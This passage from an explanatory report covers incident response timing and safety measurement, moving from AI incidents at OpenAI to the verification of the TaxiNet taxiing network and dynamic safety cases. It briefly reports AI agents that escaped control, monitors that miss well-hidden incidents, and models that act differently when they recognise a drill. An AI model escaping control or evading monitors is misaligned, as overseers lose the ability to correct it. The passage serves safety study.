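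The decision stage is the hardest to time because people may have doubts long before they give an order. GPT-4o's testers had doubts before the launch, but OpenAI didn't decide to withdraw the update until several days later. A company can shorten this stage by deciding in advance which alerts stop a job automatically and who can order a halt otherwise. It also needs enough people to handle several alerts at once, or a queue will form, as one did in the San Francisco blackout.

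An automatic rule will sometimes stop harmless work. Stopping a training job unnecessarily wastes computing time and annoys some researchers, so a cautious rule makes sense for training. Stopping a service that a hospital relies on could do more harm than the fault, so a human decision may be worth the delay in that case.

Repair usually takes longest. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's most capable models were still out of use nearly a week after staff stopped the agent in September. The company said it would keep training paused until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. It had already paused training for two weeks that summer to improve its security, and the new incident suggests that those improvements were insufficient. If the first repair were counted as finished when training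 resumed, its recorded time would look complete even though a gap remained. Similarly, Waymo's recalled cars all had new software when they drove into closed lanes again.

OpenAI also plans to tell the public about an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). More complex cases can take longer. The company disclosed the September incident five days after it happened. Deadlines like these help outsiders learn about incidents the company knows of, but they can't speed up the discovery of incidents its monitors have missed.

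Detection time has a similar limitation, because a company can average it only over the incidents it eventually found. A monitor that misses the best-hidden incidents may still have a short average. Better monitoring could raise the average by uncovering problems that began months earlier. This is a practical concern, since outside reviewers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in 2026.

A company can measure missed incidents by running drills. Staff can plant 100 harmless examples of forbidden behaviour in ordinary jobs without telling the people on duty, then record how many the monitors find and how long each detection takes. If the monitors find 80 within ten minutes and never find the other 20, the company should report both numbers, because the average detection time for the 80 would leave out the misses, which are the worst results.

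Drills that test halting a job are fairly easy to interpret, because the software refuses a stopped job's requests whatever the model is trying to do. Drills that test detection are harder to interpret when they depend on the model's behaviour, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Planting a copied record of past misbehaviour means the model doesn't have to misbehave during the drill, but it only tests whether the monitors can find misbehaviour that someone has already found.

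## Autonomous aircraft taxiing: tying measures to a safety case

A company that measures how long its system takes to recover still has to work out which of its safety claims a slow recovery would disprove. Researchers have done this in some detail for aircraft that use a camera to steer themselves along a runway or taxiway. They tie each measurement to one claim in a safety case and use operating data to revise the estimated risk. These aircraft are also an example of why proofs need such checks, because every safety result about them depends on a stand-in for the camera.

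### An image generator in place of the camera

Boeing is developing an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a picture from an onboard camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and how far its heading is off. A controller then steers to reduce both errors.

To prove that the aircraft stays on the pavement, an engineer has to specify which images the camera might produce. Specifying the possible inputs was easy for ACAS Xu, which takes five numbers with known ranges. But nobody can formally define every image that looks like a runway, with every possible shadow, skid mark and worn line.

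Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, got around this by training another network to produce the images. (This is Sydney Katz of Stanford University, not the Guy Katz who worked on Reluplex.) They studied a much smaller network than Boeing's that does the same job:

1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, with the aircraft at random positions and angles on one 200-metre stretch of runway.
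2. They shrank each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The originals were 200 × 360 pixels in colour, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), so 216,000 numbers became 128.
3. They trained a generator to produce such an image from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two capture variation such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
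4. They joined the generator to the network under test. The combined network has only four inputs, few enough for existing verification tools.
5. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculated the range of steering commands in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The resulting closed-loop proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across its width, as long as its initial heading error is fairly small. If it starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it gets near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards, probably because it has no time to turn.

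The proof covers only images that the generator can make. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because the generator produced flawed images at the extremes. That was sensible, but it means they partly chose the set of images for which the proof holds. They also measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make, and the worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge. This is good evidence that the generator reproduces that stretch of simulated runway. The measurements don't cover rain or dusk, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

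*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the earlier generator's unexplained extra inputs with physical quantities such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of each. The new generator also matches unseen taxiing images more closely.

Akinwande and colleagues' new proofs concern a car that brakes for an obstacle, not a taxiing aircraft. With an older generator of grey images, their method settled all 10,000 combinations of starting distance and speed, 38% of which an earlier method had left unresolved. The new method proved 6,536 safe and found a crash in the other 3,464. Most of those crashes are weak evidence of a fault in the controller, because by the benchmark's braking figures even full braking would come too late in about 32% of starting states. With the new generator and colour images,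 the method left 1,825 combinations unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera.

### An error table in place of the camera

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran Boeing's full 24-layer TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and recorded how often each true state led to each estimate. This avoided modelling either the images or the network. These are the results for heading.

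| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for position and combined both tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. A probabilistic model checker then calculated the chance that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

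An added run-time guard uses a set of rules to reject an image when activity inside the network resembles activity that accompanied past mistakes. About 82% of images pass. From a perfect start, the published probabilities imply a 1.0% chance of exceeding the 35-degree limit within two control steps without the guard, and a 0.4% chance with it. Both figures would be alarming for a real airliner, but the model is crude, with only three headings and five positions.

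If the guard rejects ten images in a row, the system moves to a safe state. In the model, each new image has the same 18% chance of rejection, so ten rejections in a row should happen about once in 30 million attempts. But low sun or a dirty lens could spoil all ten images, and the model leaves out such shared causes.

The method assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change. These assumptions matter because the network's accuracy varies with lighting. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network estimated heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the chance of the aircraft straying too far from the centre line over 40 steps.

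| Lighting | Worst-case chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3% |
| Bright, then dark | 32% |
| Dark, then bright | 37% |
| Dark throughout | 55% |
| Bright and dark images pooled, as in the earlier study | 31% |

The worst case is taken over starting conditions in which the aircraft is centred and straight at least 90% of the time. Every row uses the same network, controller and safety requirement, but a different error table. The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. An operator who saw only the pooled figure might reject a system that is much safer in daylight, or allow it to run at dusk.

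Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when the order of lighting changes is unknown. If each 20-step period adds a risk of at most ε in any lighting, then *k* periods in any order carry a risk of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. The bound covers only the kinds of lighting represented in the collected images.

### One indicator, from claim to revision

A proof or model finished before deployment can go out of date unnoticed. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) of NASA's Ames Research Center are especially concerned about practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safety margins to improve performance. Because no accident follows, the system appears as safe as before. They propose a dynamic safety case, which is updated with operating data.

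They start from a safety architecture, a map of the events that could lead to harm and the barriers meant to stop them. In their example, an aircraft taxis at 25 knots (46 km/h) on a wet runway at dusk. A controller fault or obscured markings could make it drift from the centre line and then leave the side of the runway. One of the barriers is perception failover, which disengages the neural network when its estimates are unreliable. Its indicator works as follows:

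1. The safety case claims that the failover works often enough to keep the risk of leaving the runway acceptable.
2. In 32 flight tests, the failover works 24 times, so its estimated reliability is 75%.
3. The indicator allows at most two failures in ten taxi operations under these conditions.
4. To clear the runway faster, the operator lets the network stay in control for longer before disengaging it. The next ten operations include four failures, which breaks the threshold.
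5. Pooling the tests with the new data gives a revised reliability of (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10), or 71.4%.
6. The failures also suggest that markings are obscured more often than expected, in 6.7% of operations instead of 5%. With both revisions, the estimated chance of leaving the runway rises from 16 to 24 in a million.

The risk is now 1.49 times the approved level, although it remains in the "low" category on a standard aviation scale. Reviewers who checked only the category would miss the change. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the estimated risk rises to 240 in a million, which exceeds the safety target even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

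Denney and Pai insist on counting failures against the original requirement even after the operator relaxes it. Otherwise, some failures would count as successes, which would hide the drift.

The numbers are invented, but they show a practical problem with small samples. A failover that works exactly 75% of the time, as the safety case assumes, has a 47% chance of failing at least three times in ten, which would cross the threshold and raise a false alarm. Denney and Pai use the revised risk as well as the threshold, which helps because the risk estimate changes only a little after ten operations.

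The example also seems to count operations in which the failover was not needed as successes. It records six failover successes in ten operations, but its revised figure for obscured markings assumes that they were obscured in only four. If the failover was needed only in those four, it failed every time, and the risk ratio would be about 1.7. If it was needed in all ten, the markings were obscured more often than the example assumes, and the ratio would be about 2.1. An operator has to record each time the barrier was needed, as well as each flight or taxi run.

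### How often a fallback is needed, and how often it works

UL 4600 (third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, UL, 2023) is a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. According to UL, it requires developers to build a safety case and monitor it with safety performance indicators, but it doesn't set pass/fail criteria or an acceptable level of risk. The developer therefore chooses the thresholds, and a regulator needs to know why the developer chose them and whether the vehicle meets them.

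Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, gives a strict definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), which he credits jointly to Aaron Kane. An indicator must be a measured value with a threshold, and violating the threshold must falsify a particular claim in the safety case. "Camera 1 misses 1% of pedestrians" is not an indicator by itself, because whether 1% is acceptable depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives. How smoothly a car corners is useful to know, but it is an indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

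Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) describes several kinds of safety performance indicator. Some count crashes, near misses or broken traffic rules, and others check assumptions in the design. Suppose a car has two computers so that one can take over if the other crashes, and the safety case assumes one crash a year. If one computer is crashing every ten minutes, passengers may notice nothing, but both will fail together much sooner than the developer expects. A similar indicator counts how often one of three sensors disagrees with the other two. Another counts surprises, which can help estimate how many hazards remain unseen.

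He recommends measuring how often the vehicle invokes its fallbacks and how often they work. A safety case might assume that the vehicle invokes a fallback 1,000 times a year and that the fallback works 99% of the time. The table shows the number of failures a year if either assumption is wrong.

| Demands a year | Works 99% of the time | Works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
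| 3,000 | 30 | 300 |

If the fallback's success rate drops from 99% to 90%, it fails ten times as often when used. If the fleet also needs the fallback three times as often as planned, the fleet has 30 times as many failures as the safety case assumed.

Fallbacks happen often enough for an indicator to detect this quickly. Suppose the developer investigates whenever there are five or more failures in 100 demands, which is about five weeks of data at the planned rate. A fallback that works 99% of the time has only a 0.3% chance of triggering an investigation, while one that works 90% of the time has a 2% chance of not triggering one. This assumes that failures are independent, so a mass stoppage like the one in Wuhan would need to be counted separately.

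The developer also has to define "works" in terms of safety, or the count will include fallbacks like the Cruise car's pull-over, in which the car dragged a pedestrian before stopping.

### Claims that nobody made

An indicator for the Cruise car could have exposed the danger only if somebody had claimed that the car would never move with a person underneath it and found a way to measure that. Even when the claim exists, its indicator may miss some violations. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim is false if its indicator breaks the threshold, but may still be false if the indicator stays within it. A large safety case also has too many claims to give each one an indicator.

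Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen companies, propose indicators that check the other indicators. One flags any accident that no lower-level indicator warned about. Another flags cases where an indicator for a broad claim crosses its threshold while the indicators for the narrower claims beneath it all stay within theirs. If the broad indicator counts near misses, this can reveal a gap before anyone gets hurt. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may still come too late for the developer to respond.

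Rare harms are hard to measure even when the safety claim is the right one. Denney and Pai's example sets a target of one runway departure per million taxi operations. By the rule of three, confirming that from accident counts alone would take about three million operations without a departure, or more than eight years at 1,000 a day. Measuring the barriers gives an answer sooner, but a risk estimate built from separate barriers can be far too low if one cause defeats several of them. Denney and Pai accept that there are legitimate concerns about quantifying such rare events. They suggest that a ratio such as 1.49 is more credible than the absolute risk, which seems right as long as the safety architecture isn't missing an important route to harm.

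A single rare event may not refute a claim either. Koopman describes a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that meets this limit still has about a 10% chance of at least one incident in 10 million kilometres. The chance of two or more is about 0.5%, so a second incident would be strong evidence against the claim. The developer has to judge this from the whole fleet's record, because no single vehicle drives far enough.

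### Proofs that operating data can reopen

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes how to connect formal proofs to monitoring. Each claim in the safety case links to its supporting proof. If the proof relies on an assumption about the world, the claim also links to a monitor that checks the assumption during operation. The software reopens a claim if a monitor detects a violation or if confidence in the claim falls below a set level, such as 0.95. Engineers then use the estimated cost of each piece of evidence to decide whether to repeat the proof, run a simulation or review the claim by hand.

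The researchers illustrate this with a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slowing down when radiation exceeds one limit and stopping for retrieval when it exceeds a higher one. They have built the part that runs before deployment, which updates the safety case when certain proof results change. They have only designed the monitoring and reopening of claims, so the example can't show how many false alarms engineers would face or how quickly they could repair a claim.

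For TaxiNet, such a monitor could check whether images in operation resemble the test set used by Păsăreanu and colleagues, since their results depend on that assumption. In the test set, 82% of images passed the guard. An operator could record the pass rate on every taxi run, separately for bright and dark conditions, and reopen the safety claim if it fell to 70%. The operator could also update the error table by comparing the network's position estimates with precise satellite positioning.

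Koopman goes further in his slides *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), asking whether the usual definition of a safety case is broken because it refers to "a given operating environment", while real environments change and nobody can define them completely. Monitoring makes a safety case less dependent on a fixed, fully defined environment, but the guard's pass rate would reveal a change only if the new images produced network activity that matched the guard's rules. Those rules came from mistakes that TaxiNet had already made, so an unfamiliar kind of image could pass the guard and still cause an error.
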